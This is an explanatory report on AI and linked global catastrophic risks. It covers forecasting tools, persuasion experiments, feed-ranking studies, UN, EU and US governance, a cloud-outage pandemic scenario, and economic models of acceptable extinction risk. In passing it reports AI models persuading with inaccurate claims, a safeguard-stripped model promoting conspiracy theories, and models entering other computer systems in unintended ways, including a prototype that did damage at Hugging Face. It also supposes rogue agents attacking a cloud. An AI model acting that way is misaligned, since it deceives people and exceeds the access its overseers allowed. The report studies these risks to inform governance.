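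In 2025, about 38 million farmers in 13 states received these forecasts by text message. The monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, but then stalled, and much of central India stayed dry for almost three weeks. On 20 May, both models had predicted this pause. A farmer who had relied on the news from Kerala might have planted far too soon.

The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, reports that 31–52% of surveyed farmers changed when they sowed or how they prepared their land. According to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*, the telephone survey covered two of the 13 states. It relied on farmers' own accounts, had no comparison group and did not measure harvests.

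A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that such forecasts change behaviour. In *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly assigned 250 Indian villages to receive a monsoon forecast, crop insurance or neither. Farmers who received a more favourable forecast than they had expected cultivated more land and spent more on inputs such as seed and fertiliser. The trial used a different forecast, from the Potsdam Institute in Germany, which predicts the monsoon about 40 days ahead. J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, says this forecast would have been right about 73% of the time over the past fifty years. The trial supports sending farmers a good long-range forecast, but it can't show how much the AI version helped in 2025.

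India's weather service launched its own AI-assisted monsoon forecast in May 2026. It covers 3,196 blocks, which are subdivisions of districts, and forecasts up to four weeks ahead with an error of about four days, according to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026). The same month, the service predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, but it arrived on 4 June. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth cite this nine-day error in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (2026) but do not attribute it to the new system. They argue that farmers most need advice on what to do in a particular field as the forecast changes. A farmer who has already sown cannot use a corrected forecast without money for more seed.

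### A contact-tracing app

The best estimate of lives saved by a digital warning comes from a tool that did not rely on AI. The NHS COVID-19 app, launched in England and Wales in September 2020, used Bluetooth to record which other users' phones were nearby. If a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the app alerted people who had been close enough to catch the virus, usually within four hours. It could reach strangers on a bus, whom a human contact tracer could not have identified. It also kept working when cases surged, while human tracers reached fewer contacts per case.

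Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, estimate that the app's alerts prevented about 1 million infections and 9,600 deaths in its first year. The plausible range for deaths, 4,600 to 13,000, is wide mainly because nobody could observe how much people reduced their contacts after an alert, so the team had to assume a figure.

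A change in the app's settings supports the claim that the alerts helped. On 29 October 2020, its operators lowered the threshold for sending an alert, and the number of alerts per case rose 2.9-fold. An earlier study estimated that the number of infections prevented per case rose by a similar factor, 2.4 to 2.8. The alerts were also well targeted, since recipients were always at least twice as likely to test positive as a random adult, and at one point 26 times as likely.

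The app depended on public cooperation at every stage. About 40–55% of users who tested positive agreed to alert their contacts. An alert also required both people to have the app. At the peak in June 2021, 29% of those eligible had contact tracing switched on, so if users and non-users mixed at random, the app could link about 8% of pairs of people (0.29 × 0.29). A surge in alerts that summer, which newspapers called the "pingdemic", then attracted bad publicity. By September the share with contact tracing on had fallen by about a quarter, to 22%, which reduced the share of pairs the app could link by about two-fifths, to about 5%.

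### How persuasive AI has become

A warning works only if people believe it, so AI could help by explaining a danger well or do harm by arguing that the danger is a hoax. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well frontier models of the past year could change people's minds. They asked paid participants to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. Participants did not know whether their partner was human.

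| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The debaters after coaching based on the AI's methods | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the subjects, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still won, apparently because it wrote more. Its average message had 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI's messages to human length and speed, AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

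This speed let the AI make about 37 claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limit. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and volunteers whose partner made more inaccurate claims were barely more likely to suspect dishonesty. In 2025, Hackenburg and a larger team had tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

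In another experiment, AI also persuaded people to give more money than human canvassers did. Volunteers could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

Most of the change did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the volunteers again after 5 to 10 months. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The team also found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating, four and a half months later. If a tenth of the public had one such conversation, average opinion would move by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points by the follow-up. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the team has not tested this yet.

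The volunteers were also paid to focus for about 14 minutes, and they were talking to strangers. Few people would give a campaign's chatbot that much time, and many would more readily believe a doctor or neighbour they know.

### Falsehoods in elections

Evidence from real elections is less dramatic than evidence from experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide in 2024. Half were not meant to deceive anyone. For example, one campaign used AI to translate a speech. People could have produced most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. These findings fit Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI as an ordinary technology, but anyone can check the cases behind them.

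Individual cases are hard to interpret. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost a close race, but the loss had other possible causes, so nobody can say how much the recording affected the result.

The 2024 count is a poor guide to the present because it covered content that journalists had noticed, such as fake videos and recordings. Persuasive private conversations leave little public trace, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. Disinformation could still leave a society unable to agree on what its problems are, as Bales fears, but the 2024 elections do not show this happening.

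### Conversations that correct false beliefs

The same persuasive ability can weaken false beliefs. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it and their evidence for it to the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which answered that evidence point by point over three exchanges. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. People who believe conspiracy theories often have detailed reasons, and a model can respond to all of them, unlike a general leaflet.

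Later experiments by overlapping teams mostly strengthened the result. The conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not depend on special trust in machines. But when the researchers reversed the task, a later model with its safeguards removed was as good at making uncertain people believe a conspiracy theory as at talking them out of it.

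The model became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. Developers can therefore favour truthful persuasion to some extent. But someone who wants to spread a falsehood can use a downloadable model without that instruction. If a health ministry and a group that opposes vaccines have equally persuasive models, the outcome will depend largely on who reaches more people and whom those people already trust. Hackenburg and colleagues add that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, although cheap persuasion might help small charities compete with richer rivals.

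### Finding common ground

People who accept a warning may still disagree about who should pay for the response. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help people find a shared position. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote their opinion on a divisive question. One language model drafted several group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the draft with the best overall predicted ranking, then revised it after the members criticised it.

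Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This advantage is modest, since 50% would mean no preference, but AI can also serve many groups at once. The participants' groups ended the process less divided than they began, and the revised statements took account of minority objections.

Agreement on a statement is an early step towards a collective decision. The participants did not have to raise taxes, accept a quarantine or persuade supporters who had not taken part. International negotiators also have interests that better wording cannot reconcile. The experiment shows that AI can help willing people describe what they agree on, which is useful in a crisis. It did not test whether they would keep an agreement that required sacrifices.

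### The ranking of social media feeds

Many people argue about politics on social media, where algorithms choose which posts they see. In 2025 Piccardi and colleagues reported an experiment on X during the 2024 American election campaign. About 1,250 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility towards political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some volunteers and up for others.

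After ten days, people who had seen less hostility felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who had seen more felt about two points colder. The researchers did not need the platform's permission to run the experiment. The results suggest that a company could reduce hostility without deleting any posts, but the change was small and the experiment doesn't show that it would last.

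An earlier, longer experiment found no such effect. During the 2020 campaign, researchers working with Meta gave tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranking. The users spent less time on the platforms, but after three months their political attitudes were not measurably less polarised. The two results are compatible because a chronological feed does not remove hostile posts. On Facebook, it also increased the amount of political content people saw.

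Both experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users while their friends, politicians and newspapers carried on as before. If a platform changed everyone's feed, politicians might find that insults no longer drew attention and write fewer, which could have a larger effect than either experiment detected. They might also learn to express the same hostility in ways the program did not recognise.

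## How governments and international bodies handle the linked risks

Governments have divided the authority to act on global catastrophic risks among many laws, treaties and informal agreements. Some cover disasters in general but leave the decisions to each country, while others cover a single field, such as disease or banking. The newest cover AI, and many of those depend on voluntary commitments.

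### Disaster planning under the Sendai Framework

The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction is the UN's main agreement on disasters. Governments adopted it in March 2015, and it runs until 2030. Its seven global targets include fewer deaths and wider access to early warnings, but it is not legally binding and carries no penalties. When it endorsed the framework, the UN General Assembly noted that exposure to disasters had grown faster than vulnerability had fallen.

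The Sendai Framework applies to large and small disasters, natural or human-made, and to related technological and biological hazards, according to PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework at a Glance*. It therefore covers a blackout caused by faulty AI as well as an earthquake. In its 2023 study of existential risk and rapid technological change, UNDRR argues that the framework also covers existential risk. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva non-profit, wrote the study, which proposes 30 strategies for governing AI and biotechnology.

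Few governments have used this wide scope. The institute searched the reports that countries submitted for the framework's midterm review and found that almost none mentioned technological risk. Its co-chief executive, Maxime Stauffer, told a UN meeting in 2023 that governments and international organisations change their budgets only after disasters. If so, they will be poorly prepared for a catastrophe that has never happened.

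The UN's official list of 302 hazards had a similar gap, with no entry for AI. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked specialists which of the listed hazards could grow into a global catastrophe. Drawing on 254 responses, published research and two expert consultations, they selected ten, including pandemics, nuclear weapons, antimicrobial resistance and the disruption of communication networks. The specialists could not choose AI because it was not on the list, but Stauffer and colleagues added it and climate change as processes that can create or worsen other hazards. For example, AI could escalate a conflict or miss the start of an epidemic.

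One briefing note concludes that governments prepare for events of known frequency and manageable severity, which leaves them unready for worst cases. It connects AI with other dangers more directly than most official documents do, but it is not binding and says little about AI's protective uses. UNDRR's *From heatwaves to cyber threats* (2025) describes an updated list of 282 hazards that includes cyberattacks and pandemics and stresses that hazards can trigger one another.

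### Emergency platforms and the Global Digital Compact

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a set of 56 non-binding commitments. One concerns "complex global shocks", which severely disrupt a large share of the world's countries and affect several sectors at once. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed "emergency platforms" for such shocks, which would temporarily bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies. His 2023 proposal listed pandemics and the loss of global digital connections among the possible causes of these shocks.

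The Pact asked the Secretary-General to work out how platforms would operate, but required that they respect national sovereignty and not become permanent bodies. A platform could therefore gather the right people quickly, but could not give them orders. Its main advantage for linked crises is that it responds to the effects of a shock, so governments would not first have to settle whether AI, an attacker or a storm had caused it.

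The Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact, is also non-binding and covers internet access, data, online safety and AI. In it, governments committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on how to govern AI. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025.

### The UN's panel and dialogue on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, who serve for three years and do not represent governments or companies. It assesses only non-military uses of AI, which excludes some of the most dangerous links between AI and other risks, such as those involving nuclear warning systems. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven areas, one of which combines security, systems and the environment.

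The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports that the panel found few methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems. The panel also said that governments need evidence to make good rules, but clear evidence may come too late to act on.

The report informed the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In their September summary, the co-chairs acknowledged that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The panel has since begun to publish thematic briefs, and its first full assessment is due in 2027. The second dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to seek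 agreement on priorities before governments review the Compact that September.

By early December 2026, the two processes had produced assessments and a timetable, but no rules. The panel can still influence rules that others make. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the panel with the scientific bodies on climate and biodiversity. Such bodies need scientists free from political influence and governments willing to use the findings.

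The climate example also shows how slow this can be. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990, and global emissions were still rising three decades later. AI abilities can change substantially between annual reports. The AI panel expects agents to soon handle tasks that take programmers days or weeks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

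### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The European Union's binding AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The harm must significantly affect the EU market, because of the model's reach or its possible effects on matters such as public health, safety or basic rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer calculations if they are just as capable.

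Developers of these models have to test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which singles out four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

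Researchers usually use "systemic risk" to mean the risk of a breakdown that spreads through a system's connections, whatever its cause. Liu and Renn (2025), in *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk*, add that small causes can have disproportionately large effects and that the damage crosses administrative boundaries. They think conventional risk management cannot handle such risks.

Suppose most of Europe's hospitals use the same modest program to decide which patients to treat first, and its developer trained it with a tenth of the calculations in the Act's threshold. A fault could disrupt all the hospitals at once, which researchers would call a systemic risk. It would not count as one under the Act unless the program's abilities matched those of the most advanced models, although the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses cover some medical software. But if a frontier model helped one person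 make a pathogen, this would count as a systemic risk under the Act, even if the person worked alone and no network failed.

The Act therefore connects AI with pandemics and cyberattacks, but mainly by requiring each developer to examine what its own model could cause. Nobody has to work out what would happen if a pandemic and a software failure happened at the same time. Other EU laws are closer to what the researchers mean by linked risks. For example, a 2022 law on digital resilience in finance lets regulators inspect the technology suppliers that many banks share.

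### Voluntary promises in the United States

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title refers to AI in general, because Trump ordered federal agencies that day to call AI "super intelligence". Bostrom uses the term more narrowly, for a machine far more capable than people.

The companies promised four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from entering other computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team will make sure the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will also check it, and an independent board committee will oversee the whole arrangement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects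 the promise about unintended access with incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also names no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. But journalists and investors can see whether a company has kept a public promise, and American regulators can sometimes act against companies that mislead customers.

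After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they also agreed to have minimum standards in place, and to aim for a first review by each board committee, by 31 January 2027. A new government group, the Super Intelligence Force, reportedly has 120 days from its creation on 4 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)).

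Voluntary promises can take effect much sooner than laws. The accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing, whereas the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models more than five years later. The accord also clearly applies to models still in training. It is less certain how far the Act covers a model that its developer never releases, such as the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But nobody can fine a company that ignores the accord when a rival gets ahead.

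### Slowing down and talking to rivals

The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Amodei had called for such limits on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

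Inviting in evaluators is the easiest of these proposals to adopt because a company can do it without falling behind. Coordinating on pace is harder. Competition law often forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, so companies might need a government's permission. An agreement among American companies would also leave Chinese companies free to continue.

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with a further exchange due by November. The dialogue is not binding on either country, but the channel could help prevent a mistaken retaliation, as could the hotline that security experts from both countries proposed that month. The channel could also build some of the trust that countries need before they slow AI development together, although neither government has agreed to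 do that.

### A cloud failure during a pandemic

One scenario can test all these arrangements. Suppose a severe influenza pandemic is in its third month when a flaw in a large American cloud company's automation shuts down data centres on three continents. Hospitals lose their patient records, laboratories cannot report cases, and vaccine factories cannot track their supplies. The company's engineers rely on a frontier model to find faults, but it runs on the same cloud, and full repair takes ten days.

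| Who | What they could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company | Repair the service and choose which customers to reconnect first | May not know which customers matter most for health |
| National governments | Declare an emergency, send help and perhaps order the company to put hospitals first | Little power over data centres abroad |
| EU cybersecurity authorities | Demand a first report within 24 hours and impose fines later | Cannot repair the service |
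| The EU's AI Office | Investigate if a frontier model contributed | No role if ordinary automation was at fault |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Advise countries and share data on the outbreak | No authority over cloud companies |
| UN Secretary-General | Bring the others together in an emergency platform | Cannot give orders |
| Companies that signed the accord | Check their own models | Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, have not signed |
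| The United States and China | Tell each other that the failure was an accident | Each has to believe the other |

The company and its home government would have most of the practical power. An American president could try to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put urgent orders ahead of others. The International Health Regulations, a binding treaty, require countries to report dangerous outbreaks to the WHO. But the WHO's advice during an emergency is not binding, and the United States left the organisation in January 2026. The Sendai Framework would give nobody any power during the crisis, and would help only if a government had already used it to plan for such a failure, for example by having hospitals keep offline copies of their records.

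The authority to decide who is reconnected first would matter a great deal. Suppose engineers can restore a tenth of the cloud each day and health services use 5% of it. If the engineers reconnect customers in random order, health services wait five days on average. If they start with health services, those are all back within half a day, and everyone else waits only about six hours longer on average. This requires no extra engineers, but someone has to draw up a priority list beforehand and have the power to enforce it in several countries. None of the international bodies in the table has that power.

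### One body or many

Some reformers would respond to this gap by strengthening the UN. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, a review of a report of the same name, Lopez-Claros and Miller (2026) argue that existing institutions were built for a more stable world. Their organisation, the Global Governance Forum, wants governments to hold a conference to revise the UN Charter and make international cooperation more enforceable. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, also wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Its *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) warns that the present system is fragmenting.

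In the scenario, a powerful central body could combine knowledge that is now scattered. Health officials know which vaccine factories are essential, and cloud engineers know which machines those factories depend on. But changing the UN Charter requires the approval of two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The United States is unlikely to agree soon. In September 2025, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the US government rejected centralised global governance of AI. One mistake by a central body could also affect every country, as a mistake by a shared supplier could.

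Separate regimes keep specialists in charge of what they know and can start with whichever countries are willing. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, offers aviation as a model. She credits the UN's aviation agency, founded in 1944, with replacing a patchwork of national rules and contributing to a dramatic fall in accident rates. The analogy is limited because airlines need common rules to land in each other's countries, whereas a government can use AI at home without anyone's permission.

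When separate regimes handle linked risks, each can do its job while nobody deals with the links. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the Global Challenges Foundation report that Lopez-Claros and Miller reviewed, finds this problem in climate policy, which governments handle apart from energy, food and finance. The foundation does not think any one institution could manage all these risks, and it favours coordination at every level from cities to global bodies. To prepare for a cloud failure, for example, health agencies and cloud companies might rehearse an outage together and agree on the order of repairs. Such an agreement would need no new global body, though governments would still have to enforce it.

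A related dispute is whether to regulate AI or make society more resilient in general. Resilience would help more in this scenario, because offline records and a second supplier would be useful whether the cause was a software flaw, a hacker or a solar storm. Rules for frontier models might not help, because ordinary automation caused the failure, as it did at AWS in 2025. They could matter if the engineers' model had made the fault worse.

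If AI agents brought down the cloud and kept attacking it during repairs, backups would still help, but someone would also have to find the agents and shut them down. Rules that require developers to monitor their models and report incidents could save days, given how slowly OpenAI noticed the intrusion at Hugging Face. General resilience also offers less protection against an engineered pathogen, which can spread before people have a vaccine. Resilience measures and rules for AI developers compete for money and officials' attention, but they deal with different parts of the problem.

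### Countries with little say

Developing countries have a further objection. Stauffer told the 2023 meeting that technological risks often originate in the global north although every country is exposed to them. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies in these two countries make almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most countries, including some rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models.

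Poorer countries also have weaker defences. For example, only a third of small island states have a warning system that covers several kinds of hazard, according to UN DESA's *From Risk to Resilience*. In the cloud scenario, a clinic in such a country might wait longest for its records if the company reconnected its most valuable customers first, and the country's government could do little to change that order.

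The countries raising this objection do not necessarily want the strictest rules. At the same meeting, India's representative, Pramod Kumar Mishra, compared AI with nuclear energy and the internet and asked whether governments should spread fear of AI or encourage it. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, warns in Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* that AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. A country without them could be harmed both by a slowdown that delayed useful tools and by a race that ended in disaster.

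Every country can take part in the UN dialogue, and a small island state will help lead the next one, but the dialogue has no power over the companies that build the models. The EU can fine those companies because they want to sell to its 450 million people, and the American government can summon their executives to the White House. A small country has neither advantage. It might gain some influence by buying cloud services jointly with its neighbours, under a contract that sets hospitals' priority for repairs.

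## Attempts to add up the gains and the dangers

A government that slows AI gives up some growth and some cures, and one that lets it advance freely accepts more danger, so either choice implies a view of AI's net effect. Economists and philosophers have tried to express that trade-off in formulas. Forecasters have estimated how likely the dangers are, and official bodies have assessed them or asked people to rank them.

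### Growth against the chance of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. (A journal published Jones's final version in 2024.) In his first model, a society uses powerful AI for *T* years. Consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and each year carries an extinction risk δ:

consumption = today's consumption × e^(*gT*)

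chance of survival = e^(−δ*T*)

As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Jones measures this by how many years of average consumption a year of life is worth. In the United States that number is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year. The society should stop using the AI when the number reaches *g*/δ, the growth rate divided by the risk. With growth of 10% a year and a risk of 1%, a figure he admits is made up, it should stop at 10.

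How soon the value of a year of life reaches 10 depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which describes how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's. When γ is 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's level. When γ is 2, it is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption rises by 57%.

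| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society should not use the AI at all, even if γ is 1. Poor people value extra consumption more, so in this model they should accept more risk than rich people.

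The second model treats the danger as a single gamble at the moment of adoption. AI then raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, or makes consumption infinite at once. It may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The largest risk worth accepting is:

acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
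|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because well-being is already close to its ceiling. Longer lives justify far more risk, because the deaths from other causes that AI prevents offset the deaths it might cause.

Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. In Jones's model, with infinite consumption and γ at 2, lowering the discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because extinction then destroys more of what people value. If lifespans double, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer.

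Jones's calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each individual faces the same odds. Many people think extinction is much worse, and Jones says this view could justify lower limits. He also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. Tom Houlden added both in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post for non-economists. In August 2025 Houlden found that an error in the code had hidden some cases in which a pause was the best choice.

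### When faster technology is safer

In Jones's models, AI is the only extinction danger, so a society that gives up AI is safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a world that is already dangerous. In its simplest model, the yearly risk δ depends only on how advanced technology is, and the chance that humanity survives indefinitely is e^(−*X*), where *X* is the sum of the yearly risks.

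Faster progress lowers *X* because the world spends less time at each dangerous level. If a stage of technological development takes ten years at a risk of 0.1% a year, it adds 1% to *X*. At double speed it takes five years and adds 0.5%. The risk in a given year may rise, since the more dangerous inventions come sooner, but the total falls. If progress stopped, the yearly risk would stay where it was for ever and catastrophe would eventually be certain. Catastrophe would also be certain, at any speed of progress, if the yearly risk never fell towards zero.

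In the second model, the yearly risk first rises and then falls, because people become willing to give up more consumption for safety as they grow richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop. In their model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Otherwise extra consumption stays so attractive that people never spend enough on safety. With γ at 1.5 and a present risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points.

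Faster technology can raise the total risk in at least two ways.

The danger may come more from *developing* technologies than from having them, as a step risk does. If the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ (zeta), the total risk of developing a given set of technologies is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1), because faster development takes less time. If ζ is 1, as when each experiment carries a fixed danger, speed doesn't change the total risk. If ζ is 2, perhaps because hurried experiments interfere with one another, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. Good policy can make faster development safe over a wider range of ζ, but this depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing sewage for new diseases, rather than measures like protective equipment, which every laboratory needs separately.

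Protection may also improve independently of the pace of technology. In one of their examples, safety policies and tools cut the yearly risk by a factor of (1 + *t*)² over *t* years. If dangerous technology grows as the square root of (1 + *t*), the yearly risks add up to 2 over all time and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the risks add up without limit and the chance of survival falls to zero.

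This second case matters most for AI. The argument for speed assumes that all technologies accelerate together, but AI speeds up some much more than others. For example, Anthropic's models found flaws in open-source software far faster than volunteers could fix them.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate that is above zero and "may easily be high". A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), interpreted this to mean that leaders should almost never slow down. But it also quotes a passage from the paper saying that if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth makes the transition more dangerous, and there can be a safest speed. The 2024 draft also says that its argument does not count against regulation, because strict regulation is one of the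 main things that growth is supposed to bring sooner.

Critics doubt that rich societies will buy safety in this way. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a commenter on an early draft argued that countries that fear conquest will pay for dangerous weapons, however rich they are. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version tied risk to consumption, when the worst risks plausibly come from technology (*Summary*, a forum post on his work). Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model resolves this objection. The objection about rivalry is harder to answer, because their model has a single planner who sets policy for the whole world. They accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

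### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only the interests of people now alive. His first model supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would let them stay as healthy as 20-year-olds, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

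This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success brought only 20 more years, the limit would be 33%.

The first figure is an average over very different outcomes. At a 96% risk, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, but in 96 cases out of 100 everyone would die at once. Bostrom therefore adds further models. In some, each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. In others, safety research reduces the danger over time, so the choice is when to launch.

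A rough calculation shows that waiting to launch can raise or lower a person's chance of reaching the new era. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5% die each year, and the risk of launching is 20%. If a year of research cuts that risk to 15%, a person's chance rises from 80% to about 83% (0.85 × 0.975), so waiting is worthwhile. If research cuts it only to 19%, the chance falls to 79%. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when research makes steady but fairly slow progress, because very fast progress soon removes the need to wait and very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify waiting. For many settings he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

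Haggstrom objects that the paper leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A reader on the forum LessWrong predicted that people would quote the calculation to argue for speed and ignore its limits. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view.

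The reply is fair, but it means that nobody should read the 97% as a recommendation. The models give different answers to the same gamble mainly because they value different things. Suppose AI carries a one-time 10% risk of extinction:

| What counts | Is a 10% risk acceptable? |
|---|---|
| Consumption, with γ at 2 and growth of 10% (Jones) | No; the limit is 4.9% |
| The same, and AI also halves the death rate (Jones) | Yes; the limit is 29% |
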